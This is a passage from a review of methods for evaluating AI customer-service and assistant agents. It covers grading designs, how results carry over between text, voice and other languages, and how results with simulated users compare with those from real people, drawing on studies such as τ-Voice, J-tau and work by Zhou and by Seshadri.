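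The most promising approach to grading is to let code decide whatever it can. In Tool-Veritas, code checks the facts, such as whether a record changed, and a language model judges only what code can't, such as whether the agent explained the result properly. The model can't overrule a failed check, which probably explains why the experts found no false passes. In TurnFlow, a model extracts the evidence and code applies the rule, so a reviewer can see whether the evidence or the rule caused a wrong verdict. Neither design helps when the answer key is wrong. Tool-Veritas's 95.5% agreement was also measured on its creators' own tasks, so it may be lower on others.

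Grading each run several times and taking the majority verdict removes some of a model grader's random error. If a grader is wrong 10% of the time and its errors are independent, the majority of three gradings is wrong 2.8% of the time. In practice the improvement will be smaller, because a model that misreads a rule once is likely to misread it again. The criteria should also stay fixed between gradings, or the vote will combine verdicts on different questions.

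Human review can catch every kind of error, but it is slow. At 11 minutes per run, checking eight runs on each of 115 retail tasks would take almost 170 hours, whereas a random sample of 100 runs would take about 18 hours. The sample needs to include runs that passed, because reviewing only the failures, where developers already look, can only lower the recorded failure rate and would have missed the three false passes in τ²-bench retail.

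Better prompting can also make simulated users follow their instructions more often. Teja and colleagues had the model playing the user write down, before each message, which options it had tried, what had happened and what to do next. The share of bookings in which it followed its instructions rose to 96.0% with the brief assistant and 94.2% with the assistant that repeated details, so the assistant's style no longer made much difference. But the share fell from 25.2% to 16.8% for the smallest model they tested, so researchers should test the method on their own simulated user before relying on it.

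A benchmark can record who caused each failure, whatever its grading method. Nguyen and colleagues label the errors of the agent and of the simulated user separately. Barres and colleagues checked their software and task descriptions before they assessed the simulated customer. This is the right order, because a simulated customer that correctly follows a faulty instruction can appear to have made the mistake. If the simulated customer did make the mistake, the researchers can repeat the conversation. Deleting the conversation is riskier, because if a system's confusing replies cause the customer's errors, deletion would remove some of that system's worst conversations from the results.

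Suppose that 24 of 100 runs are recorded as failures, and that reviewers who read all 100 find no false passes. They attribute 17 of the failures to the system, four to the simulated customer and three to a wrong answer key. The three runs with the wrong key were successes, since the system did what the customer wanted. The four runs in which the simulated customer made errors can't be scored until someone repeats them. Without them, the failure rate is 17 of 96, or 18%. After they are repeated, it could be anywhere from 17% to 21%.

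## Do results carry over between test formats, languages and voice?

A system's failure rate usually changes when researchers change the test format or language, or switch from text to speech. The ranking of systems stays the same more often, but the exceptions are large enough to mislead someone choosing between two systems. There is much less evidence on whether a system still fails on the same tasks after these changes.

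### Three ways a result can carry over

Suppose two systems, A and B, attempt the same ten tasks in a text chat. A fails tasks 1 to 3 and B fails tasks 1 to 5. The table shows what might happen when researchers repeat the test in three other forms.

| Test | A fails on | B fails on | Same failure rates? | Same ranking? | Do the old failures recur? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text chat | 1–3 (30%) | 1–5 (50%) | | | |
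| Noisy phone calls | 1–6 (60%) | 1–8 (80%) | No | Yes | All |
| Another language | 8–10 (30%) | 6–10 (50%) | Yes | Yes | None |
| Scripted user | 1–8 (80%) | 1–5 (50%) | Only B's | No | All |

If both systems keep their failure rates, they also keep their ranking. A stable average doesn't guarantee the same ranking. If A's rate rose to 50% and B's fell to 30%, the average would still be 40%, but B would rank ahead of A.

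A company that already uses an AI system needs to know whether its failure rate carries over. If the company is choosing between two systems, it matters more whether their ranking carries over. A developer who tests a system in chat to find what to fix before opening a phone line needs the same failures to occur on the phone.

### Changing the user's side

Chen and colleagues compared four formats on the same 200 cases from an earlier version of TurnFlow.

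| Format | Passed |
|---|---|
| Fixed history | 32.5% |
| Replay | 35.0% |
| Reactive simulated user | 36.5% |
| Scripted disclosure | 43.5% |

Scripted disclosure uses templates to present each fact at a set point. A simulated user sometimes omits a fact, rephrases it or brings it up at a different moment in response to what the system has just said. Chen and colleagues therefore attribute the higher pass rate to an easier test, not a better simulated user.

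The other three formats differ by at most four percentage points, or eight cases, but more than eight individual verdicts may have changed. Eight fewer passes could mean that eight passes became failures, or that 40 passes became failures and 32 failures became passes.

In a further test, Chen and colleagues found that verdicts often changed when a model was given a conversation from another model. They picked scenarios that one model had passed and another had failed, each in its own conversation with the simulated user. When the failing model received the user messages from the passing model's conversation, it passed 45.8% of the time. When it received the whole conversation, including the other model's replies, and wrote only the last reply, it passed 62.5% of the time. Models that had passed now failed 54.2% of the time with the user messages from a failing model's conversation, and 60.4%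 of the time with the whole conversation. As a control, models were also given their own conversations again. In that case, 3.6% of verdicts changed when only the user messages were reused, and none changed when the whole conversation was reused.

Every pair started with opposite verdicts, so any change had to bring the second model into line with the first. The direction of the changes is therefore no evidence of influence, but the very large difference from the controls is. That difference might be somewhat smaller with a different control, because a fresh conversation between the same model and the simulated user could also change a verdict.

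The selection also means that borrowed conversations would change fewer than half of all verdicts. For example, if two models disagree on 30% of scenarios, and borrowing changes half of the verdicts on those scenarios and 4% of the rest, about 18% of all verdicts would change.

Testing systems on conversation histories from other systems can also make them look more alike than they are. Suppose A passes 60 of 100 scenarios and B passes 40, with 30 that only A passes and 10 that only B passes. If B is then tested on A's histories and its verdict changes in 60% of each of those two groups, B gains 18 passes and loses six. The gap shrinks from 20 points to eight, but A still ranks higher. This could affect any benchmark that gives every system the same history written with other models, as MultiChallenge does.

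Changing the model behind the simulated user mattered less, at least when the rules for its behaviour stayed the same. Chen and colleagues tried three models as the simulated user on 100 scenarios. No tested system's pass rate moved by more than four points, and the ranking of the four systems did not change.

### From text to speech

*τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) turns the 278 retail, airline and telecom tasks of τ²-bench into simulated phone calls. The caller and the agent exchange audio in steps of a fifth of a second and can talk over each other. GPT-4.1 writes the caller's words, and a speech synthesizer reads them aloud. In the clean condition, callers have American accents, never interrupt and call from a quiet place. The realistic condition adds other accents, background noise, gaps in the audio, coughs, interruptions and remarks to someone else in the room.

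The table gives pass rates. For the three voice systems, the first figure is for clean calls and the second for realistic ones.

| Tasks | GPT-5 in text | OpenAI voice | xAI voice | Google voice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retail | 81% | 71%, 45% | 48%, 39% | 45%, 30% |
| Airline | 83% | 48%, 40% | 46%, 36% | 28%, 30% |
| Telecom | 90% | 28%, 21% | 58%, 40% | 20%, 18% |
| All | 85% | 49%, 35% | 51%, 38% | 31%, 26% |

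The overall ranking is the same for clean and realistic calls, but the gaps between systems vary widely by type of task. OpenAI's and xAI's systems have almost the same average, yet on clean calls OpenAI's leads by 23 points in retail and trails by 30 in telecom. A company that handles returns and a phone company would therefore have reason to choose different systems.

Voice systems have since improved quickly. According to Sierra's *𝜏-voice* page, the best pass rate rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, when xAI released Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. These seem to be results for realistic calls. The best text agents pass about 85%, so the best voice system still failed about twice as often (33% compared with 15%).

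These results don't isolate the effect of speech, because the text and voice systems are different models. GPT-4.1, which does not reason at length before it answers, passed 54% of the tasks in text. The best voice system on clean calls was three points behind it, but 34 points behind GPT-5. The best way to isolate the effect would be to connect one text model to speech recognition and synthesis and test it in both text and voice. Sierra's software supports this, but the company had not yet published such a comparison.

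The grading also differs slightly between text and voice. Sierra describes the evaluator as identical for both, but Ray and colleagues used a language model to check whether the voice agent had given the required information, because matching exact text works badly for spoken answers. This may make the voice test a little more lenient.

One system can get different scores even on the same benchmark. The news article *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports that Artificial Analysis measured 52.1% for Grok Voice Think Fast 1.0. That is 15 points below Sierra's figure, but still ahead of OpenAI's newer GPT-Realtime-2 (39.8%) and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live (37.7%). *τ-Multilingual* (Ray, dos Santos Paiva and colleagues, September 2026) reported an average of 75.1% for the same Grok model over six languages. It used 150 tasks and a stronger model as the caller, so the higher score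 can't be read simply as further progress.

Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues added the features of a realistic call to the clean retail calls one at a time to measure the effect of each. Averaged over the three systems, accents lowered the pass rate by ten points, interruptions and similar behaviour by seven, and noise by four. But accents lowered the pass rate of xAI's system by 18 points and that of Google's by only one, which moved xAI from second place to last. The accents came from synthetic voices, so the effect with real speakers could be larger or smaller.

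Voice systems sometimes fail tasks that text models pass. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues reviewed 43 failed clean calls on tasks that two text models had passed and most voice systems had failed. They attributed 34 of the failures to the agent and nine to the simulated caller. Only ten of the agent's errors were mistakes in transcription, while 13 were mistakes in reasoning. Because the researchers chose tasks on which text and voice results differed, the review cannot be used to estimate how many failures text and voice have in common.

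Stanford AIMS Lab's *tau-Voice* page now offers 8,382 individual verdicts from six systems, which makes a proper comparison possible. The lab fitted a statistical model that gives each system an ability score and each task a difficulty score, with an adjustment for the test condition. Given one pass and one failure that were not used to fit it, the model assigns the pass a higher probability of passing about 85% of the time. This suggests that tasks that are hard for one system tend to be hard for others, although some of the accuracy comes from differences between the systems.

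### Other languages

In τ-Multilingual, Grok completed the most tasks in each of the six languages, but failure rates were close to those in English for only some of the others. Averaged over five configurations of three voice systems, task completion in Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi was within 3.2 points of English, while Mandarin was 8.4 points lower and Korean 14.7 points lower.

Many of the Korean calls failed at the start, when the agent had to find the customer's record. Korean callers give their family name first, and agents often entered it as the given name. In repeated tests of the GPT and Gemini systems, the exact lookup succeeded in 81 to 85% of English calls and 26 to 56% of Korean calls. Text agents completed 82.0% of the tasks in Korean, compared with 40.9% for voice agents. The text agents again used different models from the voice agents, but their results show that most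 of the tasks can be done in Korean.

SEATauBench, by Nguyen and colleagues, tests agents in Mandarin, Vietnamese, Thai, Indonesian and Filipino. On average, three text agents passed 62% of runs in English, 61% when only the conversation was in another language, and 51% when the policies, tool descriptions and database were also in that language. A test that translates only the customer's messages could therefore miss most of the drop in pass rate.

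Nguyen and colleagues also correlated the English results with those in the other languages, across nine combinations of three models and three domains. Pass rates correlated strongly, at 0.90 to 0.96, where 1 is perfect. The correlations were only 0.49 to 0.88 for consistency, which they define as pass^3 divided by the single-run pass rate. English results are therefore a better guide to how often an agent succeeds than to how reliably it repeats a success. Even pass rates had exceptions; for example, Qwen3-235B did best on retail in English (59%) but worst on retail when everything was in another language (25%).

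### Two Japanese versions of the same test

In *J-tau*, Yano, Hirako and colleagues (2026) built a Japanese version of τ-bench. After a model translated the material, they replaced American names, airports and prices with Japanese ones, had people review the text, and repaired faulty tasks. For comparison, they made a second Japanese version with SEATauBench's translation method, which keeps the American names and prices. On the retail tasks, a pair of models ranked in opposite order in the two versions.

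| Retail tasks | gpt-oss-120b | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 85.7% | 82.5% |
| J-tau | 75.7% | 49.1% |
| Japanese, SEATauBench method | 62.9% | 69.0% |

One possible cause is the prompt for the simulated customer. J-tau gives the customer's general rules of conduct in Japanese, while the other version gives them in English and adds an instruction to speak Japanese. With the Japanese rules, the customer more often ended the conversation before the agent had finished.

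Yano and colleagues tested this by putting the English rules into J-tau. Four of the five models each passed between eight and 26 more of their 342 runs. But gpt-oss-120b went from 259 passes to 258, so the prompt does not explain why it scored 13 points lower on the second version. Kimi K3 was not among the five models, so the prompt could have affected its score.

Errors in the test better explain gpt-oss-120b's drop. A language model classified 54 of the failures in the second version as test errors, compared with seven in J-tau. The difference of 47 is about enough to account for the 44 passes that gpt-oss-120b lost. The main problem was that the tools had Japanese descriptions but accepted only English values. In one run with another model, the customer wanted to cancel an order, and the agent entered "no longer needed" in Japanese, following the tool's description. The tool rejected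 this twice, and the agent gave up.

Kimi K3's low score on J-tau seems to have a different cause. τ-bench's prompt includes an instruction to produce JSON, a data format for computer programs. When this instruction was in Japanese, Kimi K3 often sent the customer JSON instead of a normal message, and the run failed. Removing the instruction raised its telecom score from 67.0% to 84.8%. Yano and colleagues did not repeat this on the retail tasks, so the size of the effect there is unknown. Still, the reversal probably has more to do with flaws in the two tests than with which model is better at Japanese customer service.

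The other models mostly kept their rankings. The rank correlation between the two versions' published retail scores is 0.81 across all 14 models tested on both, and 0.92 without Kimi K3. (A rank correlation of 1 means the same order, 0 means no relationship, and −1 means the reverse order.) The average pass rate still fell by about 11 points from J-tau to the second version.

A difference in how researchers count runs can also look like an effect of language. The original τ-bench software left out runs in which an agent kept sending empty replies or unreadable tool calls. Under that rule, the small model Qwen3.5-4B scored 85.3% on the retail tasks in English. Yano and colleagues counted such runs as failures, which lowered the English score to 50.9%. Under the same stricter rule, the model scored 6.7% in Japanese on J-tau. The original English score is 79 points higher than the Japanese one,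 but 34 of those points come from the change in counting.

### Tasks with little in common

All of these comparisons use the same or nearly the same tasks. There is little evidence on whether a system that does well at customer service also does well at other tasks, such as resisting a false claim. Most results for different kinds of task come from different sets of systems, so they cannot be correlated.

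Calculated from TurnFlow's published scores for nine models, the rank correlation between its two hardest categories, projects that have grown too large and unanswered questions, is 0.67. The correlation between unanswered questions and setting aside a preference is about −0.17, largely because Kimi K3 came first in one and last in the other. Without Kimi K3, it would be about 0.2. With so few models, the correlations show only that a good result in one category does not guarantee a good result in another.

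Results agree much better between different types of customer service. Across the 18 models in J-tau's main results, the rank correlation between airline and telecom tasks is 0.96. It is this high partly because the 18 include very small models, which do badly at everything. Among the eight models that do best on airline tasks, the correlation is 0.80. But both types of task are customer service, so they are not very different tests.

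Voice systems can rank differently depending on what researchers measure. Grok completed the most tasks in τ-Multilingual but had the lowest score for natural and correctly spoken replies (52.3%, compared with 67.5% for the best configuration). On Artificial Analysis' *Speech Agent Arena Leaderboard*, Grok Voice Think Fast 2.0 succeeded at 94.7% of tasks but came ninth in the main ranking, an Elo rating based on comparisons between systems. The first-place system, a version of Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, succeeded at 74.6%.

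A low correlation between two tests can also come from noise. If $r_{11}$ and $r_{22}$ are the correlations of each test with a repetition of itself, then the correlation that researchers should expect to observe is

$$r_{\text{observed}} = r_{\text{true}}\sqrt{r_{11}\,r_{22}}.$$

If the scores from two runs of each test correlate at 0.7, two tests of exactly the same ability would also correlate at only about 0.7. A convincing study of different tasks would therefore need to run the same systems several times on every test. It would also need enough systems of similar strength that the weakest ones do not produce most of the correlation.

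## Do results with simulated users hold for real people?

Success rates with simulated users can be well above or well below those with people. On τ-bench's tasks, one agent succeeded in 63.6% of conversations with people and in up to 77.8% with simulated customers. In a later study of mostly the same tasks, the same agent succeeded in 40% or less of conversations with some simulated customers. The customer service studies with people each tested only one agent, so they cannot show whether agents would rank the same with people as with simulated users.

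### The same tasks with 451 people

Zhou and colleagues had people and 31 language models play the customer in all 165 original τ-bench tasks, always with GPT-5.2 as the agent. Three separate groups of participants each covered every task once, giving 495 human conversations. Participants read the customer's instruction, chatted until they thought the task was finished, and then filled in a survey.

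The agent looked better with most general-purpose models playing the user than it did with real people. The four models that developers had specially trained to imitate people produced success rates below 63.6%. Zhou and colleagues attribute these low rates to the models' trouble with complicated instructions rather than to realism.

The simulated customers also wrote differently. The table compares people with GPT-4o, one of the 31 models.

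| Share of the customer's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| Polite words such as "please" or "sorry" | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| Signs of uncertainty such as "maybe" | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| A change of approach such as "let's try" | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, the customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name, a ZIP code and, if possible, the order number, the participant typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273". The agent could not find the account, so the participant tried a user ID, and later didn't know which order the purifier was in. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, gave the same details in full sentences, said it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns, compared with eight for the participant.

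Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated customers create an "easy mode" for agents. This is plausible, but they did not change one behaviour at a time to see which affects success. They also counted words across the whole conversation, so a frustrated message may not be a reaction to an agent's error. In one of their examples, a participant becomes curt after the agent opens the wrong reservation, while GPT-4o, as the simulated customer, stays polite. But the participant had given the agent that reservation number. *CUEing User Simulators* (Kantharuban and Mueller, 2026) reanalyses the human conversations and attributes the failure of this one to the customer.

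### When customers disagree with the benchmark

The survey asked participants whether the agent had completed their task. They judged 70.6% of the runs that τ-bench scored as failures (about 127 of 180) to be successful, and 33% of the runs it scored as successes (about 104 of 315) to be unsuccessful or only partly successful. Their judgments therefore differed from τ-bench's scores on nearly half of all runs. Participants were no more likely to call a run successful if it had passed than if it had failed.

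The participants could be wrong, because they couldn't see the database and might not notice that the agent had changed the wrong order. A customer who receives a refund against the rules also has little reason to complain. Conversely, an agent that correctly refuses a request passes the benchmark but doesn't give the customer what they asked for. The survey had a separate answer for clearly explained refusals, and 81% of the runs with this answer had passed. Some disagreements probably come from errors in τ-bench, because these were the original tasks, before anyone corrected their answer keys.

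A company would want to know both whether the agent did the right thing and whether the customer thinks it did. Language models are a poor source for the customer's opinion. When GPT-5.1 rated conversations that people had also rated, its score for how human the agent seemed was 1.11 points higher than theirs on a three-point scale. It also gave higher ratings for willingness to use the agent again, but slightly lower ratings for whether the task was complete.

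### Measuring the gap

An overall success rate can match by accident if a simulation makes easy tasks too easy and hard tasks too hard. Outcome calibration error avoids this by comparing success rates within groups of tasks of similar difficulty. If $s_b$ is the success rate with simulated users in group $b$, $h_b$ is the rate with people, and $w_b$ is the group's share of the total, then

$$\text{outcome calibration error} = \sum_b w_b\,|s_b - h_b|.$$

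Here is an invented example:

| Tasks | Share of tasks | Success, simulated | Success, people | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 40% | 90% | 75% | 15 points | 6 points |
| Medium | 30% | 60% | 60% | 0 | 0 |
| Hard | 30% | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 6 points |
| All | 100% | 57% | 57% | 0 | 12 points |

The two averages are identical, but the outcome calibration error is 12 points. The error would be zero if all the tasks were in one group, so it depends partly on how finely researchers divide the tasks.

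Zhou and colleagues sorted tasks into five groups by the agent's average success across all the simulated customers. The three groups of participants differed from one another by 8.1 points on this measure, which is a realistic target for a simulation. GPT-4o came close with an error of 9.6 points, compared with 17.2 for GPT-5.1 and 33.9 for GPT-3.5-turbo.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's outcome calibration error matched the human figure of 8.1 points, although the model did not behave much like a person. It scored 60.3 out of 100 on Zhou and colleagues' overall index of similarity to people, which combines behaviour, ratings and outcomes, while people scored 92.7. DeepSeek-V3.1 was the most similar model at 76.0, but its outcome calibration error was higher, at 11.9 points.

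Instructing a simulated user to act more like a person can increase the error in outcomes. Zhou and colleagues told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration, and tested it on 50 tasks. The share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the 11% for people. But the share of uncertain messages rose from 7% to 13%, further from the 6% for people, and the outcome calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

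### Does simulation underrate hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues first tested how much the choice of simulated customer matters. They kept GPT-4o as the agent on τ-bench's 115 retail tasks and changed only the model playing the customer. GPT-4o's success rate was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Each figure is an average of three runs, and the difference is about three times its standard error, so it is unlikely to be due to chance. In TurnFlow, changing the model that played the user had moved scores by at most four points, probably because fixed rules determined what the user would do.

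They then recruited people in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. To choose tasks for them, they ran the retail benchmark five times with GPT-4o as both agent and customer. They picked 18 tasks, three for each number of successful runs from zero to five. Each participant did four tasks.

The simulated success rate on these 18 tasks was 50% by design, and the rate with US participants was 45.2%. The success rate with people was 30.8% on tasks that had always failed in simulation and 39.0% on tasks with a simulated rate of 60%. Seshadri and colleagues conclude that simulation underestimates agents' success on the hardest tasks and overestimates it on moderately difficult ones.

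The first half of that conclusion is weaker than it looks, because the same runs were used to pick the hardest tasks and to measure the simulated success rate on them. An agent that succeeds on a task 20% of the time has a 33% chance of failing it five times in a row. If tasks are chosen because the agent failed them every time, it will therefore tend to do better when they are repeated, even with the same simulated customer, because of regression to the mean.

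The share of the gap that regression to the mean explains depends on the mix of tasks. If every success probability from 0 to 100% were equally common, tasks with no successes in five runs would have a true average success rate of about 14%. If easier tasks were more common, in line with GPT-4o's 68% on the whole retail set, that average could be around 25%, which would account for most of the 30.8%. If the agent nearly always passes some tasks and nearly always fails the rest, regression to the mean would explain much less.

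Another experiment by Seshadri and colleagues suggests that the difficulty levels were unstable. They added a short instruction telling the simulated customer to limit polite phrases and ran the 18 tasks five more times. The overall success rate fell only from 50.0% to 46.7%, but 11 tasks moved to a different difficulty level. The new instruction may have caused some of these changes, but others are probably due to chance.

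Regression to the mean explains very little of the gap on the moderately difficult tasks. If every success probability were equally common among tasks, those that succeeded in three of five simulated runs would have a true average success rate of about 57%, still far above the 39.0% with people. The evidence that simulation overstates success is therefore stronger for these tasks, although there are only three of them.

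A direct test would keep the 18 tasks at their original difficulty levels, rerun the simulation and compare the new results with those from people. If the AI system still failed the hardest tasks almost every time in simulation, the gap between simulated users and people would be real. One possible reason for it is that simulated customers resemble one another and run into the same problem every time, while some people find a way around it.

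### Which people?

Agents may also serve some groups worse than others. Seshadri and colleagues recruited White Americans who mostly speak Standard American English and Black Americans who mostly speak African American Vernacular English, which has its own grammar and vocabulary.

| Participants | Success rate | Outcome calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Standard American English | 50.6% | 11.7 points |
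| African American Vernacular English | 39.4% | 20.3 points |
| Standard American English, 55 and over | 52.1% | 14.5 points |
| African American Vernacular English, 55 and over | 33.4% | 20.5 points |
| India, 18 to 34 | 46.2% | 18.9 points |
| Kenya, 18 to 34 | 43.5% | 15.6 points |
| Nigeria, 18 to 34 | 43.7% | 17.6 points |

The difference between the two American groups remained clear after the researchers accounted for age, education, experience with AI and the difficulty of the tasks. Runs in which the agent chose the right action but got a detail wrong were more common with speakers of African American Vernacular English (39.0%, compared with 25.2%). The differences between countries were not statistically significant.

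Dialect and race were correlated in the American sample, so the study can't isolate the effect of wording. A follow-up could rewrite the same customer messages in both dialects and test whether the agent makes different mistakes.

The simulation's success rate of 50% is almost the same as the rate for speakers of Standard American English. A company that relied on the simulation would not learn that the agent failed about 61% of the time with the other group. Even for the first group, the outcome calibration error was 11.7 points, despite the similar averages.

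Small samples inflate these errors because the formula ignores the direction of each gap, so chance differences don't cancel out. Only 22 speakers of African American Vernacular English were 55 or over. They had four conversations each, or about 15 per difficulty level, so even a perfect simulation of this group would show an error of about six points. The group's error of 20.5 points is well above that, but differences of a few points between groups could easily be due to chance.

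Telling the simulated customer where it comes from had mixed effects. Giving it an Indian name and a home in Mumbai reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points. A Kenyan name and a home in Nairobi increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points, and the equivalent change for Nigeria made almost no difference. The researchers reassigned the tasks to difficulty levels each time, so some of these changes may again be due to chance.

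### Human-like wording and human-like results

Kantharuban and Mueller tested whether simulated customers that sound human also produce results like those of real people. They used 483 of the conversations that Zhou and colleagues had collected, leaving out tasks that τ²-bench had since dropped. The agent was again GPT-5.2, which had succeeded in 61% of them. They compared ordinary models with several methods for making a simulated customer more realistic, usually by adding a description of a particular kind of person.

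| Simulated customer | Agent's success rate | Failures blamed on the customer |
|---|---|---|
| People, for comparison | 61% | 21% |
| GPT 5.4 Mini, no persona | 70% | 29% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, no persona | 40% | 35% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite, no persona | 40% | 9% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with PPol personas | 27% | 88% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite with CUE personas | 73% | 16% |

PPol is a method that searches for instructions that make a model behave like a person. With Gemini, it scored highest on an automatic test of human-like behaviour, though its developers had optimised it for the features this test measures. But it produced a success rate less than half the human one. GPT 5.4 Mini without a persona came much closer to the human rate, although a model comparing its conversations with human ones could almost always tell them apart.

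Kantharuban and Mueller's method, CUE, turns recorded conversations into instructions for a simulated customer. It brought Gemini's success rate closer to the rate with real people, made no difference with GPT 5.4 Mini, and lowered Llama's from 40% to 26%, further from the rate with real people.

The results for the two ordinary models at 40% also show that simulated customers can make an agent look better or worse, depending on the model. A company therefore can't correct every simulated result by subtracting ten points.

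### Who causes the failures?

The studies disagree about how often people cause the failures. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with people and 45 with simulated customers. They blamed the user in 62.2% of the conversations with people and 40.0% of the simulated ones, a difference of about two standard errors. Kantharuban and Mueller blamed people for 21% of failures, while the share for simulated customers ranged from 9% to 94%.

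Quality control is a likely reason why people got so much less of the blame in the second study. Zhou and colleagues had a model check how well each participant had played the role, and kept only the conversations it accepted. This would have removed some of the people who misread their instructions or invented details, and with them some of the failures that users cause. The agent's ability does not explain the difference, because Seshadri and colleagues used the older GPT-4o, which should have made more mistakes of its own and left a smaller share of the blame for users.

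The rules for assigning blame also matter. In one failed run, a customer gave the user ID "noah_ito_3850", a ZIP code and the first name Noah, but did not give a surname when the agent asked for it. Kantharuban and Mueller blame the agent, because the surname was in the ID. Another reader might blame the customer for not answering.

They also had a category for problems with the test environment, such as a conversation reaching its length limit. Their published rates imply that about three quarters of the failures with the ordinary Gemini model fell into it. The 9% in the table is therefore little evidence that Gemini played the customer well. (The mistakes of simulated users, and how to keep them out of a failure rate, came up in the section on benchmark errors.)

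### Tutoring and writing

The results look better when researchers ask for ratings of an assistant. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) collected 909 conversations in which 107 people worked with one of nine AI assistants on a mathematics problem or a document, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o simulated the same users, and a model rated the assistants in the simulated conversations.

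For each assistant, the researchers averaged the ratings at each of three difficulty levels in tutoring and for each of three document types in writing, which gave 27 averages per task. The rank correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.61 for tutoring and 0.55 for writing. The correlations rose to 0.77 and 0.70 when GPT-4o also received a profile of each user, which covered things like message length, knowledge of the subject and preferred tone.

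These correlations would probably be lower for new users. Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from the same human conversation that they then simulated, so GPT-4o received information about how that person had behaved in it. A fairer test would use profiles from earlier conversations. Part of the tutoring correlation may also come from both sides giving lower ratings on harder problems, which doesn't show which assistant is better. In writing, people rated all the assistants about equally except for the two small Phi-3 models, so the ratings give little basis for ranking the others.

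No simulation could predict individual conversations perfectly, because people differ too much. In 35.3% of 34 pairs of participants who worked on the same problem with the same assistant, one person reached the right answer and the other did not. On writing tasks, the two participants' ratings differed by more than one point in 41.9% of 186 pairs.

Simulated users still differ from people more than people differ from one another. Kantharuban and Mueller compared the quality of the finished documents, which a model scored from 1 to 10. When two people wrote the same document, their scores differed by 0.85 to 1.48 points on average. Scores from the best simulation differed from those of its human counterpart by 2.21 points, and scores from another method differed by 5.80.

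*Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) used the same 909 conversations to test models trained specifically to rate assistants as a user would. These models agreed with people's ratings more than ordinary models did. But they only read conversations people had already finished, so the result doesn't show that they could hold the conversations themselves.

### Why researchers still use simulated users

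Benchmarks use simulated users mainly because they are cheaper than real people. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 on their human conversations, or $11 each, and the conversations took more than 20 minutes on average. Simulation cost less than 3% as much, so they could go on to test 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5, without recruiting anyone else.

Simulation is also easier to repeat. A developer who changes an agent's instructions can test both versions with the same simulated customers in one afternoon. With people, the second test needs new participants, who may differ from the first group. This makes simulation useful for finding faults and for broad comparisons, even when its success rates are wrong.

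The human studies also have limits. Participants were playing a role. A real customer might try harder to get a refund, or might give up sooner because nobody is paying them to finish. Most participants were crowd workers, who regularly do paid online tasks. In Zhou and colleagues' study, all participants lived in the United States and 89% spoke English as their main language.

Comparisons with ordinary chatbot use suggest that role-play doesn't explain all the differences in behaviour. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (Liu, Yun and colleagues, 2026) had simulated users attempt the tasks from 1,000 real conversations. The real users wrote an average of 150 words per conversation. Users simulated by three ordinary models, each given a generic and a more detailed persona, averaged between 309 and 2,102 words. They also gave more praise and more background information. *Screen Before You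 Serve* (2026) also found that simulated conversations with a customer-service agent were much longer than those with its actual customers. These findings don't by themselves show how much the success rate would change with real users.

Better simulated users may narrow the gap. In *Towards User Simulators That Stay on Task and Still Sound Natural*, Gul, Laban and colleagues (2026) trained a model to do both. Its conversations met their standards for 46.2% of tasks, compared with 14.1% for the best earlier simulator. Given Kantharuban and Mueller's results, even conversations that meet these standards need a separate check against outcomes with real people.

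### Checking a simulation with a smaller human sample

Zhou and colleagues recommend testing agents widely in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks. The set should cover every type of task and include both easy and hard ones. Researchers should estimate each task's difficulty from separate runs, so that regression to the mean doesn't distort the comparison.

Suppose an agent fails in 25% of simulated runs on a large benchmark. Researchers draw 100 of the tasks at random and run each one with a different real person as the user. The agent fails 36 of these tasks with real people and 24 with simulated users. As with a faulty grader, the simplest correction is to add the 12-point difference to the overall simulated rate, which gives 37%.

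This correction can be less precise than using the human results alone. Suppose that, out of 100 tasks, the person and the simulation both fail on 15, only the person fails on 21, and only the simulation fails on nine. The standard error is 5.3 points for the 12-point difference and 4.8 points for the human failure rate of 36%. When the two failure rates are similar, this simple correction improves precision only if the human and simulated verdicts on individual tasks have a correlation above about 0.5, and here it is 0.31. Averaging several simulated runs of each task can help, as can PPI++, a weighted version of the correction.

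If the purpose is to choose between agents, people need to try at least two of them, including the closest competitors. Researchers should randomly assign participants to agents and check whether the ranking matches the one from simulated users. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) shows why this direct check is needed. The researchers made a simulated user favour one agent in its feedback. The agents' scores and ranks changed, but none of four existing sets of tests for simulated users detected the favouritism.

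A ranking check needs more people than many studies recruit. *UXBench Pro* (Hong, Lei and colleagues, 2026) cites a review of 548 user-experience studies with a median of 20 participants. If 20 people have one conversation each and 60% succeed, the standard error is 11 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between success rates of 60% and 70%, researchers need about 350 conversations per agent. At $11 per conversation, testing two agents would cost nearly $8,000.

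Researchers also need to decide in advance which human conversations to exclude. Removing people who misunderstood the task or gave up makes the sample less like the public. It is safer to exclude only spam and conversations with technical faults, and to report the results with and without any other exclusions. If researchers use some of the conversations to improve the simulated user, they should test it on different people and tasks.

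The sample should include enough people from each group the agent will serve for researchers to report each group's results separately. If the agents' ranking reverses with real people, or the agents fail much more often with one group, the researchers should choose an agent based on the human results and collect more of them before relying on the simulation again.

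## How often do conversations with real people fail?

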